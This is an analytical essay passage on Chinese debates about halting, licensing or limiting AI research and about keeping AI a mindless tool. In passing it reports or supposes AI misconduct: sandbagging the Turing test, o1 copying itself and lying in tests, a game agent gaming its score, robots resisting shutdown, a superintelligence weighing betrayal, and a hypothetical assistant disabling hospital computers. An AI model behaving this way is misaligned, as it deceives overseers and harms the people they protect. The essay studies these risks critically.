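Jiang thanked Wei for a vivid answer and then introduced his tiger analogy. Wei had given him evidence that engineers don't stop voluntarily. But the traffic lights are a poor example of a tiger, because Jiang's argument depends on a danger that nobody can remove once the technology has matured. Wei could see the flaw in advance, and engineers could fix it by making the car check the online signal against its camera, without giving up driverless cars.

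Stopping AI at its source also requires people to recognise dangerous research at an early stage. Everyone knows what a tiger cub grows into, but in 2017 even experts disagreed about what deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo, would become. Wei thought the best prospects lay in imitating the brain. He said that deep learning bore only a forced resemblance to it, since its networks had a single type of unit, often more than a hundred layers where the cortex has six, and no feedback from higher layers to lower ones. He expected it to fail as a route to brain-like AI within a few years. ChatGPT, released five years later, was built with deep learning. A committee that had asked Wei in 2017 which line of research to stop might well have stopped the wrong one. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't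 foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects, changing it is slow and expensive.

Jiang could answer that ignorance is itself a reason to wait, and Lin unintentionally strengthened his case. Yu had said that human society's highest principle is to go on existing, and that AI would violate it if it led to human extinction. Lin replied that this would not necessarily happen, because humans and AIs each had a 50 per cent chance of wiping out the other. Jiang asked why anyone should then develop AI at all, which is hard to answer if one accepts those odds. Lin may have been joking, because he later told a journalist that humanity was unlikely to destroy itself. He said that the environment, not any one species, had caused earlier extinctions. This is poor reassurance, since people have hunted several species to extinction and no earlier species could build nuclear weapons.

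Jiang also worried about people merging with AI. When an aerospace employee asked whether people and AI could evolve together, he answered that joining the two would let someone control people's thoughts. He argued that people know who they are through their memories, and might no longer know if someone could implant memories. He said the merger might just be a gentle way of exterminating us.

### Falling behind

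Lin mainly objected that stopping would not work if only one country did it. If China gave up AI, American and British scientists would speed up, and China would be as "backward and beaten" (落后挨打) as it had been a century earlier, or worse off. Zhu reported that the investor Kai-Fu Lee had raised a similar concern in The New York Times a couple of weeks before the debate, writing that the greatest threats from AI were to the balance of the world economy and of global power.

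This is a strong reply to Jiang's argument about jobs. A country that kept robots out of its factories might lose its export markets to one that didn't, and its workers would then lose their jobs anyway. As with Zhao's super-AI, the reply is much weaker against the risk of extinction, because the winner of the race would not survive either. It also does not rule out an agreement among several countries.

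Lin also defended research itself, saying that the people who use science cause the harm, not the scientists. He granted that his own field kills animals to study consciousness, which Jiang might call an evil, but said the resulting knowledge can save patients with brain diseases. The comparison with animal experiments supports weighing benefits against harms, but Jiang had just said that the harms of technology were growing faster. Lin's point about users does not cover the kind of machine that worried Jiang, which could hurt someone without any user choosing it. Lin himself told another questioner that a conscious robot with the goal of preserving its own body would do its utmost to survive.

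### Wei's limit on consciousness

Yu noted that ethics already restricts cloning research, and Wei responded by proposing a similar law to keep AI research away from human consciousness. The law would also apply to the brain-inspired research he favoured.

Wei drew his reasons from two films. In *I, Robot*, the heroes try to save a robot that its maker wants to destroy because it alone has developed self-awareness and dreams. In *A.I.*, as Wei retold it, a couple replace their lost son with a robot boy who never ages. After they die, he longs for them endlessly and finally sinks himself in the sea. Although the argument was about danger to people, the conscious machine is the victim in both stories. The stories therefore best support Wei's limit as a way to avoid creating something that can suffer, a reason Jiang and Lin did not discuss. Films are also weak evidence. In *阐释的偏差*, the Fudan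 philosopher Xu Yingjin argues that science fiction has misinterpreted AI and given the public needless hopes and panic about it.

Cloning law works because it prohibits a specific act. Since 2021, implanting a cloned or gene-edited human embryo in a womb has been a crime in China in serious cases. A doctor knows whether he is doing this, and a court can establish afterwards whether he did. Wei could not name a comparable act that would produce consciousness, which he considered an open scientific question. He described consciousness as emerging from a whole system, so studying the parts separately may not explain it. If so, a laboratory could cross his line without knowing it.

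His wording also assumes that researchers copy the functions of the brain one after another and can stop before the last. Lin listed six such functions: perception, learning and memory, and emotion, which people share with animals, and language, thought and consciousness, which scientists generally regard as unique to humans. Today's language models can use language and do a good deal of reasoning, but their developers achieved this by training them on text rather than by copying the brain. A law against imitating human consciousness might not apply to such a model even if it were conscious.

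Jiang also warned that AI systems with bad intentions might secretly agree to fail the Turing test so as not to alarm people. He offered this as an addition to Wei's proposal, but it undermines any version of the limit that relies on talking to the machine. Inspectors would have to look inside the system and know how to recognize consciousness there.

Lin rejected the limit. He expected conscious robots to become a very important direction for brain-inspired AI, and was sure that states would put large resources into them. The field has since taken a somewhat different course. Huang told 智东西 that his institute wants robots that can cope with any situation, a goal that concerns ability rather than consciousness. He thinks human consciousness in the narrow sense has not appeared in AI, but that AI already responds in ways that resemble conscious behaviour. If he is right, developers can produce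 such behaviour while pursuing ability alone, and a ban on projects that aim at consciousness would not cover their work.

### Jiang's exception

Jiang conceded that "if we don't do it, others will," and recalled that Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt of German work on an atomic bomb. Late in life, Einstein signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. Jiang thought Einstein had come to see that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had supported it only because he had no choice.

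Jiang then cited his new book, *今天让科学做什么* (What should we let science do today?), which sorts science and technology into four types. He mentioned two in the debate: controversial work that is unnecessary, and controversial work that a country now has to do, such as AI. His example was military AI, which he said the Americans were keenest on. He said that if China also developed it, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite" (两弹一星), the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite between the 1950s and 1970.

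He didn't say what that spirit would require, but the government's statement on the day of China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, suggests one answer. The government said that China had been forced to build the bomb, promised never to use it first and proposed a world summit on banning and destroying all nuclear weapons. A similar policy on military AI would mean building it for defence, renouncing some uses and working for a ban. But a promise not to strike first suits nuclear weapons because they can deter without being used. Armies use AI every day, to sort intelligence or steer drones, and a rival would find it hard to tell which uses a country had given up.

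For AI in China, the exception largely undoes Jiang's call to stop. Rivals are most likely to pursue the technologies that promise the most power, and these are often the most dangerous. If a country may develop a technology because a rival is doing so, the call to stop applies mainly to technologies that no other country badly wants. Liu Yidong, by contrast, counts escalating arms races among the dangers and wants countries to cooperate rather than compete.

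Part of Jiang's position holds if the exception covers only what a rival forces China to do. No foreign army compels a local government to subsidise robots that merely save money, so his advice on factories still makes sense. However, he counted all AI among the things a country has to do, while his argument supports this only for military AI. Military and civilian AI are hard to separate, because software that recognises objects for a delivery robot can do the same for a drone. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, warn that comparisons with nuclear technology overlook real differences in what AI is and how it affects security, and that Cold War thinking reduces the world to two rivals. They criticise the idea of copying nuclear controls for AI, which Jiang did not propose, but their point about Cold War thinking also applies to his picture of a China that only responds to America.

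The word "now" in Jiang's classification suggests that the necessity might pass. Einstein's case shows that the work may continue even then. By late 1944 the Allies had evidence that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project because its original purpose had gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan in August 1945. Anyone who relies on Jiang's exception should therefore say in advance what would end it and who would check.

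There is little sign of whether ChatGPT changed his mind. In August 2023 he joined a panel at the Shanghai Book Fair on how ChatGPT would affect science fiction. Wen Hui Bao reported that he said ideas are the soul of the genre, and that he could tolerate a weak plot more easily than bad prose. These remarks don't show what he then thought about stopping AI. He had no obvious reason to change his 2017 position, since ChatGPT made AI look more powerful and intensified the competition that he thought left China no choice.

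## Liu Yidong's licences and pauses for dangerous research

Liu Yidong rejects Jiang's argument that a country has no choice but to pursue military AI when its rivals do. In his 2020 paper, Liu grants that nuclear weapons look necessary to any single country, because a country without them risks blackmail, but he writes that from humanity's point of view nobody should have them. He describes a "competition-mode trap", in which a country concentrates so hard on beating its rival that it overlooks the harm the contest does to both. Liu wants rules that would bind every laboratory in the world.

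### Ruin-causing knowledge

In 1999 Liu introduced the term "ruin-causing knowledge" (致毁知识) for core scientific and technical knowledge that people can use to cause devastating disasters, for instance by making weapons. His examples are nuclear fission, chain reactions, recombinant DNA and gene editing. Whether knowledge counts as ruin-causing depends on how much damage someone could do with it, whatever its discoverer intended. Otto Hahn, who discovered fission in 1938, was doing responsible research and won a Nobel Prize for it. Liu concludes that making scientists more conscientious is not enough, because even a conscientious scientist can discover what others need to build a bomb.

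None of these examples comes from AI, but in *人工智能风险研究* (2020), Liu's colleague Wang Yanyu reports Liu's warnings that AI could itself produce ruin-causing knowledge, and that it could threaten people before it surpasses them in every respect. For instance, a program that designs new molecules might find a potent poison without being aware of anything. Liu's worry therefore extends to machines that Zhao considers harmless.

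The definition depends largely on the word "core". Bomb designers need calculus, but nobody would call calculus ruin-causing. Fission is easier to classify because it is specific to nuclear technology. AI is harder because the same training method can produce a program that finds medicines and one that finds poisons. A regulator would have to decide whether the method itself is ruin-causing or only some of its uses are.

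### The four premises

One of the four premises of Liu's case for slowing down is that the benefits of frontier technology cannot offset its harms. The time the internet saves people partly offsets the time it wastes, but no amount of nuclear medicine would make up for a nuclear war. The argument is convincing for a disaster that ends civilisation, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. It is less convincing for smaller disasters, which people do weigh against benefits, as most countries did when they kept commercial aviation despite its crashes.

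Liu also holds that people cannot undo knowledge. If they dismantle a bomb, they still know how to build one. There are partial exceptions, because some knowledge is practical skill, which can be lost. In the 2000s the United States found that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank, a secret material in some of its warheads. It relearned how after several years, so the example gives Liu's opponents little support.

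His next premise is that knowledge tends to be applied. Companies and governments pay for research to use it, and the more destructive a discovery is, the more each country fears falling behind. Finally, every result raises new questions, and curiosity, competition to publish first and the pursuit of profit keep people working on them. Liu's magazine article *成也科技败也科技* (2015) adds an economic reason. A computer chip can last seven or eight years, but if customers waited that long to replace it, many technology companies would fail. Companies therefore have to keep bringing out new products, and governments support them for fear of unemployment. Liu thinks this is why warnings have so little effect on investment. By his account, the genetically modified crop industry grew a hundredfold in little more than a decade while people were still arguing about it.

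Together, the premises imply that research will continue, that some of it will produce knowledge that can cause ruin, that this knowledge will remain available, and that someone will probably use it. Since the benefits can't make up for that ruin, the only safe time to act is before the knowledge exists. Liu therefore calls for slowing or pausing seriously disputed high-risk research. He also says the danger keeps accumulating, so a devastating disaster is certain unless the world changes how it does research.

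That certainty doesn't follow. Let hₜ be the chance of such a disaster in year t if none has happened before. The chance of getting through n years is then

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

If the yearly risk stays at 0.1 per cent, humanity's chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 37 per cent, and it shrinks towards zero after that. But if the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of never suffering the disaster. So it matters whether protection improves along with the danger. Knowledge of vaccines and safety engineering is as permanent as knowledge of weapons.

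Liu's best reply is that protection tends to lag behind risk. He argues that less able people cannot detect the risks and tricks of more able people, much as drug testers in sport struggle to catch the newest forms of doping. If he is right, AI is an especially bad case, because its inspectors may one day be less capable than the systems they inspect. That would make it harder to count on risk falling steadily, though disaster still wouldn't be certain.

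### The cost of waiting

A pause can be justified without certainty because, in Liu Yidong's comparison of the two possible errors, an unnecessary pause loses time, while misplaced confidence may do irreversible harm. He therefore wants society to judge a technology by whether its harms can be controlled, however large its benefits. The philosopher Liu Xiaoting (2020), in *风险本质与发展转型*, also somewhat favours the worried side, citing the old Chinese advice to think of danger while living in safety.

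If a ten-year pause delayed medicines that save a million lives a year, 10 million more people would die. But if the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the pause saves more lives on average than the delay loses, provided it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 10 million in 8 billion, or 1 in 800. Counting future generations would make this small threshold even smaller. Liu can therefore accept that the delay does great harm and still have a strong case.

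However, the technology may also protect people from other disasters. Human Progress' *The AI Debate* describes the view that knowledge and intelligence are humanity's main tools against threats to its existence. Genetic research, which Zhao's rule on destructive technology might forbid, is an example. Let L be the loss in a disaster and C the ordinary benefits that a pause would cost. If the pause lowers the risk from the technology by d but raises the risk from other causes by e, it is worthwhile only when

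(d − e) × L > C

Liu's comparison leaves out e. If e is as large as d, pausing has no benefit, however terrible the disaster. His argument is therefore strongest for research that adds a new danger without protecting against an old one, such as experiments that make a virus more contagious only to see whether it can be done. AI research is harder to judge because it might help with almost any other threat.

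The value of d also depends on who pauses and what they do with the time. If only careful laboratories stop, less careful ones may overtake them, and d could be negative. A pause that lasts until experts settle their dispute may never end. It would be better to resume once specified controls work, which fits Liu's principle that risk control must come before innovation.

*科技重大风险研究的范式问题与价值探究* (Xu, Qiao and Chen, 2025) criticises earlier definitions of risk based on probabilities or expected losses for neglecting its ethical side, and the same objection could also be made to these sums. It does matter, for example, whether the people who bear a danger agreed to it. But anyone who supports a pause still has to believe that it lowers the danger, and the inequality shows by how much.

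### Hard ethics

Liu thinks existing research ethics cannot enforce a pause. He counts 233 countries and territories with differing rules, so scientists can go where the rules suit them. An American team carried out the "three-parent baby" technique, which combines genetic material from three people, in Mexico because the United States did not allow it, and a baby was born in 2016. An ordinary law does a lot of good if most people obey it, but in research a single discovery may be enough to spread dangerous knowledge everywhere.

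Wang gives similar evidence from AI. In July 2018 some 2,400 researchers and developers signed a declaration against lethal autonomous weapons. Two months later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Russia, the United States, South Korea, Israel and Australia opposed formal negotiations on fully autonomous weapons. Wang also describes Joseph Redmon, who invented a widely used image-recognition program but left the field because of its military uses and threat to privacy. Few followed him, since most scientists will not abandon their line of research for ethical reasons.

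Liu's remedy is "hard ethics" (硬伦理), a compulsory code for the whole world. It has five parts:

- Safety comes first, and some research is off limits. Anyone who breaks the rules may never again work or publish in that field.
- Experts in high-risk fields, including synthetic biology, gene editing and strong AI, need a licence from a national or international authority. They must examine the possible consequences of their work and change or interrupt it if they find a danger. If they can't decide alone, they must suspend the work and alert the public.
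- Every text, photograph or video that presents high-risk results carries a tracing code, which shows that its author has a licence. AI systems help to search for results without a valid code, and the authorities delete them.
- The United Nations and other international bodies establish one set of laws and ethical rules for all countries.
- Ethics becomes part of science itself. Liu says that science now works in two dimensions, phenomena and analysis, and should add value as a third.

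Under the last of these, research would not be finished until a team had established whether people should use the result as well as whether it is true. Liu also wants to control the total amount of major risk, so an authority might refuse a fairly safe project because too many others were already under way. The authority would need a way to add the risks from viruses to those from computer programs, and Liu doesn't supply one.

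### Which AI would need a licence

Liu doesn't define strong AI in the 2020 paper, but Wang offers a definition that an authority might use. He distinguishes two kinds. "Strong AI1" would wake to consciousness at some moment and set out to control people. Wang considers this more a philosophical idea than a scientific one, partly because brain science can't yet explain how consciousness forms. "Strong AI2" can adjust its goals or form new ones, and act on them. Wang thinks this kind will probably appear if developers have enough time, because they keep trying to make AI more autonomous and better at improving itself.

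Wang describes seven routes to strong AI2:

| Route | Wang's example or explanation |
|---|---|
| Machines that act partly on their own come to act entirely on their own | A South Korean gun turret that can in principle work without people |
| AI systems learn from one another | Toyota's robots, which share what each has learned |
| Devices learn directly from their users | Learning on the device itself, without a central computer |
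| A system improves its own code | Google's AutoML, which designed new AI systems in 2017 |
| A system's behaviour drifts from its original purpose | A Russian robot that left its laboratory in 2016 |
| A "seed AI" develops its own goals | A robot that built a model of itself in 2019 |
| Engineers use biological memory or artificial brains | Experiments that implanted memories in animals |

The examples are weaker than the definition. Robots that share skills can all keep the goals their makers gave them. The Russian robot reportedly rolled into the street after someone left a gate open, which is little evidence that it wanted to escape. The definition would miss another of Wang's cases, a program that OpenAI researchers trained to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no new goal, because it was still pursuing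 the score they had given it. Licensing only strong AI2 would therefore leave out powerful systems with badly chosen aims, as Zhao's ban does.

### An imaginary project

If twelve researchers at a company in Shenzhen wanted to build an assistant that decides what to work on next whenever it finishes a task, each would need a licence, because the assistant is strong AI under Wang's definition. Liu would license experts rather than projects, so the authority would check the researchers' training and record. The licence alone wouldn't limit the system's size or specify how they must test it.

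During a test, the assistant decides to look for weaknesses in hospital computers and finds a way to disable them. The researchers must interrupt the work, and if they can't agree on what to do, they must suspend it and warn the public. This duty is the most useful part of the scheme because it falls on the people who see the danger first, and they can lose their careers if they ignore it. But a full public warning would show criminals how to attack a hospital. The researchers would need a confidential office to report to, and Liu doesn't mention one.

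The threat of a lifelong ban may also backfire, because a researcher who has broken a rule by mistake has a strong reason to hide it. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, so the regulator learns about problems that it would otherwise miss. Liu could reserve the lifelong ban for people who break the rules deliberately.

Suppose one of the twelve publishes the design online without a tracing code. A search program finds the article and the authorities delete it, but only after others have copied it. By Liu's premise, nobody can undo the knowledge. Tracing codes work even less well if the company publishes nothing and sells access to the assistant. They suit academic biology, where results usually appear as articles, better than commercial AI.

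The company could move the team to a country that doesn't require licences, as the American doctors went to Mexico. Only the uniform world law would prevent this. The assistant might also design its own successor, and then an unlicensed machine would be doing the research. The rules would have to make a licensed person answerable for whatever the machine produced.

### The dilemma of forbidden zones

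A world law must specify what it forbids, and Liu explains why this is difficult. He starts from the idea that people can reach new knowledge only from knowledge close to it. Long before a dangerous discovery, they know too little to recognise the danger, and by the time they know enough, the discovery is too close to prevent. Countries won't agree to a ban broad enough to work, and the narrow ban they might agree to would fail. Liu presents this as an extension of Collingridge's dilemma.

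The history of fission fits this well. In 1930 nobody could have known to forbid fission specifically, so a ban would have had to cover most of nuclear physics. Laboratories in several countries confirmed Hahn's results within weeks of their publication in January 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard then asked colleagues to keep further findings secret, but a French team published anyway.

A ban on training large neural networks would cover most of the dangerous AI systems, but it would also stop translation programs and software that reads medical scans. A ban on assistants that choose their own goals would be easier to accept. But companies would then develop every other ability such an assistant needs, and someone could easily add the last one.

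Licences avoid part of this dilemma because a country can require them across a broad field without banning the whole field, and can start without waiting for others. But to achieve much, the licensing authority would have to refuse some projects, which means judging what the research will lead to. It would at least see projects early and could tighten its rules as it learned more.

The dilemma is a much stronger objection to the uniform world law. Liu writes that correcting a major mistake takes a shared understanding of the problem, an expectation that everyone will gain, effective joint action and other favourable conditions. He thinks environmental policy had the shared understanding but not the expectation that everyone would gain, and cites the American refusal to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. For technological risk, he says, people don't even agree on the problem, so by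 his own account the conditions for a world law do not exist.

Liu's 2024 paper on the surge in AI proposes "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case and acting despite disagreement instead of debating indefinitely. A government can do this at home by overruling those who object. Nobody can overrule a sovereign state in the same way, so the proposal helps with national licences but not with the world law. Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses bottom-line thinking more modestly in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* to argue for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems, which would make AI safer without stopping it.

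International agreement may even be getting harder to reach. According to an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, experts from many countries sign declarations about shared risks and then go back to competing. Its author suspects that defining AI risk has itself become part of the competition. Liu's partial answer is to reward safety work much better, so that many talented people have an interest in it and can stand up to those who profit from speed. But this would take a long time, and he believes there is little time left.

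Wang asks for less. He wants firm limits on research that could cause serious harm, backed by fines, loss of funding or prosecution, but he would accept an agreement among only two or a few companies, provided they put it into practice. Such an agreement would leave many laboratories unrestricted, which Liu considers a fatal flaw. But if only a few companies can build the most powerful systems, it might still cover most of the immediate danger.

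### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Nuclear weapons are a test of whether states can restrain themselves. Liu Yidong thinks the world has avoided nuclear war by luck, and points to several crises and accidents that nearly caused one. Liu Xiaoting is more hopeful. He writes that the nuclear powers quarrel constantly but don't go to war with each other, and that they have worked together to keep the weapons from spreading. Both can be right, since cooperation may lower a risk without removing it. But Liu Yidong needs some of this optimism himself, because if fear of mutual destruction and decades of treaties achieved nothing, there is little reason to expect more from a world law on research.

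Several well-known figures have proposed nuclear controls as a model for AI, a comparison that Su and Jia think is misleading. In July 2023, for example, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. AI and nuclear technology seem alike because each stands out from the other technologies of its time, but they don't necessarily have much else in common. A nuclear weapon requires large facilities that inspectors can watch and rare materials such as uranium, while AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and much of it develops through openly shared code. Su and Jia also argue that nobody can reliably predict what danger AI will pose or where it will arise, whereas nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they may not know where it is.

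Liu's scheme differs from nuclear controls. He warns that biological, nano- and AI weapons spread more easily than nuclear weapons because they don't need scarce ingredients, and he concludes that the world must control experts and their results. Su and Jia prefer flexible rules that regulators can revise as they learn, including risk assessments and supervised trials. They warn that strict controls would limit access to AI, widen the gap between those who have it and those who don't, and slow innovation.

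Which approach is better depends on whether people can recover from the first serious failure. A company can correct bad advice from a customer-service program, so a ban would be excessive. Liu's caution makes more sense for a system that could cause an irreversible disaster, because learning from the mistake would come too late. Licences would be easier to defend if they covered only systems that could cause such a disaster, though officials would often have to guess which systems those were.

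Su and Jia also understate one similarity, though they note that large language models have made computing power a bottleneck. Training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which are easier to find than a researcher with a laptop. But they take the openly available models of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that American technology embargoes don't work. Controls on computing power may therefore delay the first system of a new kind without preventing later ones from becoming common.

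The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and asked the rest not to acquire any. Su and Jia argue that if governments expect similar treatment for AI, they will hurry to develop it before the rules take effect. This is their most awkward warning for Liu, because a promise of strict licences in ten years' time could speed up the research that Liu wants to slow. To avoid this, the rules would have to apply equally to countries that are already ahead, and those countries have the most to lose by agreeing.

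## Philosophers on keeping AI a tool without a mind

In his 2025 paper, Wei Yidong advises engineers to build machines that imitate a mind but not to give them one. He would leave most research unrestricted, and a laboratory could follow his advice immediately, without a licence or a world law. Other Chinese philosophers also call AI a tool, but few say that anyone must keep it one.

### Wei's middle option

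Wei builds his classification on the word *mei* (魅), which first meant a ghost or spirit and now also means charm. "Disenchanted" AI has no mind and only calculates. "Re-enchanted" AI would be conscious and could do anything human thought can do. Wei wants AI between the two that acts as if it had a mind.

This leaves engineers a great deal of room. Wei's range runs from machines that perceive their surroundings, through general AI built on perception, to human-like AI with creative powers. He would also let machines show emotion, because he thinks chatbots with "as-if" feelings can help people's mental health. He has high hopes for neuromorphic computers, whose artificial nerve cells fire only in response to particular stimuli, like nerve cells in a brain. He expects them to use less energy than today's deep learning and to adapt faster to the unexpected. He also mentions a claim that they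 could lead to true general AI, which his limit would allow as long as the machine had no consciousness.

Wei doubts that anyone can build a conscious machine. Human brains come from genes, which silicon lacks, and human intelligence also grew out of a long cultural history that a single machine can't make up for. Imitation is technically easier, and he thinks it avoids the ethical problems. He expects a self-aware machine would very probably cause people more trouble.

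Later in the same paper, however, Wei calls artificial consciousness very likely to be achievable, because AI systems can now compete and learn from one another, as animals did when their intelligence evolved. His closing call to restrict conscious AI if necessary makes sense only if this more optimistic forecast is right, since nobody needs to limit machines that are impossible to build. And if conscious machines are likely, advice to engineers is not enough, because someone may ignore it or produce one by accident.

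He says little about how to enforce a restriction. Borrowing from António Araújo, he suggests an ethical norm that AI should remain "semi-creative", which would discourage people from designing machines that refer to themselves. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter secretly, would help control and verify the systems. It could preserve an accurate record of how a company trained a model, but nobody could tell from it whether the model had begun to think about itself.

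### When an imitation is the real thing

Wei describes his philosophical position as partly functionalist. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. Wang and Ma, who also hold this view, compare it with defining a mousetrap as anything that turns free mice into caught mice. An imitation mousetrap that catches mice is a mousetrap. By the same reasoning, a machine that imitated every function of a mind would have a mind, so the upper end of Wei's middle option would be the thing he wants to avoid.

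Wei could reply that feeling pain involves more than behaving as if in pain. That may be true of experience, but self-awareness is an ability, and a system that can reliably examine its own rules and aims has it even if it feels nothing. Wei himself distinguishes performing a task well, such as playing chess, from judging when, where and why to do it. An assistant that could make such judgements about its own work would be examining its aims. Wei might allow it as an imitation, while Zhao would forbid it if its other abilities were broad enough.

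Like Zhao's ban, Wei's limit would allow machines that are dangerous without being self-aware. Wei cites reports that OpenAI's o1 model copied itself and gave false answers in tests, and he concludes that AI needs more human supervision. But by his own account o1 has no mind, so his limit would also require ordinary safety rules for the machines it allows.

### Responsibility for what machines do

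In *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Li Jianhua argues that humans bear full responsibility for AI rather than sharing it with the machine. Robots can take part in social life through their programs, but this doesn't make them ethical subjects, because they lack self-awareness and can't explain their actions. Li thinks "robot ethics" should mean the ethics of the people who design, develop, use and operate robots.

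Li's principle is useful in court because it stops a company from blaming its product. But if a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose, the developer may blame the hospital for using it wrongly, the hospital may blame the doctor for not checking, and the doctor may blame the developer. All of them are human, so the family can't tell from the principle alone whom to sue. Legislators could solve this by making one party pay first, as many countries do with manufacturers of defective products.

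Li also expects humanity's ethical world to survive the arrival of super AI, arguing that human relations and ethical order belong only to human beings. That premise may be true by definition, but it offers little protection, because a superintelligence could take over a power grid without being part of anyone's ethical order.

### Wang and Zhang's three procedures

In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, Cook Ding carves oxen so skilfully that the work does him good. Wang and Zhang imagine a smart knife that detects every joint and cuts better than he does, and ask why anyone should build it. It would be expensive to buy and repair, farmers would have to send their oxen to a central slaughterhouse, and the cook would lose work that kept him healthy and happy.

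If the knife became cheap, the objections about cost would disappear but the cook's loss would remain. Few people in a real slaughterhouse, however, enjoy their work as much as he does. Wang and Zhang accept that machines should take over labour that damages people's health, and they think most uses of AI to extend human abilities are good. They therefore propose three procedures for deciding case by case.

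Wang and Zhang propose that a panel assess each line of research before development and decide whether it should continue. They want engineers and ethicists to judge together, because engineers, managers and officials tend to concentrate on benefits, while humanities scholars and the public care more about morals but often miss the technical problem. They consider a product suspicious if it clearly profits the company without making users' lives easier or safer, while users have to keep handing over data and signing away their right to complain.

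Ethics committees and regulators would supervise and adjust risky projects during development and use. Designers would build in safeguards, such as a timer that makes young people rest from their screens. Finally, society would review the results periodically. People should keep a "psychological distance" from AI, remembering that it is a tool, and look for other ways to live and work where necessary.

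A companion robot for old people shows how this might work. Wang and Zhang worry that such robots will reduce human contact and give children an excuse to neglect their parents. The panel could reject a robot designed to keep its owner talking for as long as possible and approve one that helps arrange visits. A year after its release, regulators could check whether owners were seeing fewer people and order changes if they were. Because regulators would repeat these checks, nobody would have to foresee every harm at the start, which Jiang's approach seems to require. But Wang and Zhang don't say who would have the power to stop a project against a company's wishes, or how much harm would justify it, so a government could adopt all three procedures without ever stopping a project.

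### A description and a demand

People often confuse the claim that AI is only a tool with the demand that it be kept one. Anyone who thinks AI can never become more than a tool has no reason to make that demand.

In *自动社会机械大脑*, the literary scholar Liu Fangxi (2025) uses Marx's analysis of machinery to classify AI as an automatic mechanical brain that belongs to society. In Liu's view, the intelligence it produces is humanity's own social intelligence, and treating it as a non-human force is a mistake. This account is purely descriptive and implies no limit on AI. Li's claim that robots are not ethical subjects is also descriptive, and the demands Li draws from it concern human conduct.

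Wang and Zhang describe AI as a tool and ask people to treat it as one. They don't ask for a ban on self-aware AI, because they think the fear of it comes from misunderstanding how AI works. In their view, AI imitates the slow, deliberate reasoning of the brain's left half but can't in principle replace the intuition and imagination of the right half. This is a weak reason for confidence, because both halves of the brain take part in most thinking, and AlphaGo's ability to spot promising moves would count as intuition in a human player. If Wang and Zhang are wrong about self-awareness, their panel could still stop research heading towards it, but only if its members first took the possibility seriously.

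Wei demands that developers leave machines without minds even if they could give them minds. His position also has an ethical advantage, whether or not machines with minds would be dangerous, because people won't have to decide if it is wrong to own a machine that can suffer or want its freedom unless someone creates one.

### Yang's "potential other"

The Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng thinks the description is becoming outdated. He told Xinmin Weekly in 2025 that people should reject the "complete tool" view of humanoid robots and regard them as a "potential other". He thinks society should decide how far the robots may interact with people and what rights they have, and firmly align their basic values with human ones. But it should not limit their capacity to evolve, and should leave them some room to learn unsupervised.

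In the same interview, Yang worried that a robot might develop a fear of being switched off, try to preserve itself and then harm people out of resentment. It is hard to see how a robot's values could stay fixed while it evolves freely, since a system that changes enough may also change how it understands its values. For example, a robot with a fixed instruction to protect its owner might conclude that the owner would be safest never leaving the house. Engineers would have to limit the robot's evolution at least enough to keep testing it.

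Yang demands more obedience from AI in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025). He prefers a self-sacrificing superintelligence to Zhao's detonator, which he says Zhao has since abandoned. This superintelligence must not try to talk people out of a shutdown order or copy itself to survive. So Yang would let AI become far more than a tool in its abilities and standing, but he would still expect it to give up its existence on request.

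The 2026 Fudan report that Yang led calls the tool view short-sighted because it hides the dangers of more powerful AI. Its main example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in August 2025 and took his own life about two months later. His father sued Google. Yang's team argues that the danger grew out of the relationship, so checking only for technical faults could not have revealed it.

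The case is evidence against treating imitation as harmless. Wei's middle option allows machines to display feelings they don't have, and a lonely person may respond to the display as if it were real. The case doesn't show that AI has stopped being a tool, and the team describes the chatbot as an algorithm without consciousness.

### Living with other intelligent beings

Wang and Ma go further than Yang and want people to drop the principle that AI may only obey. They contrast a society with one kind of advanced intelligence, where each new kind destroys and replaces the last, with one where several kinds live together and all benefit. They list nine possible kinds, including genetically enhanced people, swarms of robots and beings that exist only in virtual worlds.

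Oddly, they think superintelligence is possible but general AI is not. They argue that nobody could draw a clear line between human intelligence and a machine equal to it, whereas a far superior machine would be easy to recognise. But a blurred line doesn't make general AI impossible. As they point out, nobody can say exactly how many hairs make a man bald, and people still recognise bald men.

They also argue that a self-aware AI would have moral standing from the moment it came into existence. They draw on the American philosopher John Searle's idea that people create some facts by declaring them, such as that a piece of paper is money. In their view, humans declared their own moral standing and could do so because they are self-aware and act for themselves, so a machine with those abilities could do the same. However, Searle's theory also requires other people to accept the declaration,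 just as a banknote isn't money if only its printer accepts it. Self-awareness may be a good reason for people to grant a machine moral standing, but the machine couldn't obtain it just by declaring it.

If Wang and Ma are right about moral standing, the demand to keep AI a tool has to take effect before a self-aware machine exists, because afterwards it would amount to a demand for servants. Their argument is therefore both a reason for Wei's limit and an objection to it.

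Their hope for peace depends on both sides gaining from it. Suppose a superintelligence gains R a year by cooperating with people. It could gain a larger amount, T, in one year by betraying them, and would then gain P in every later year. If it values each year's gains at a fraction δ of the year before, cooperation is worth its while only when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

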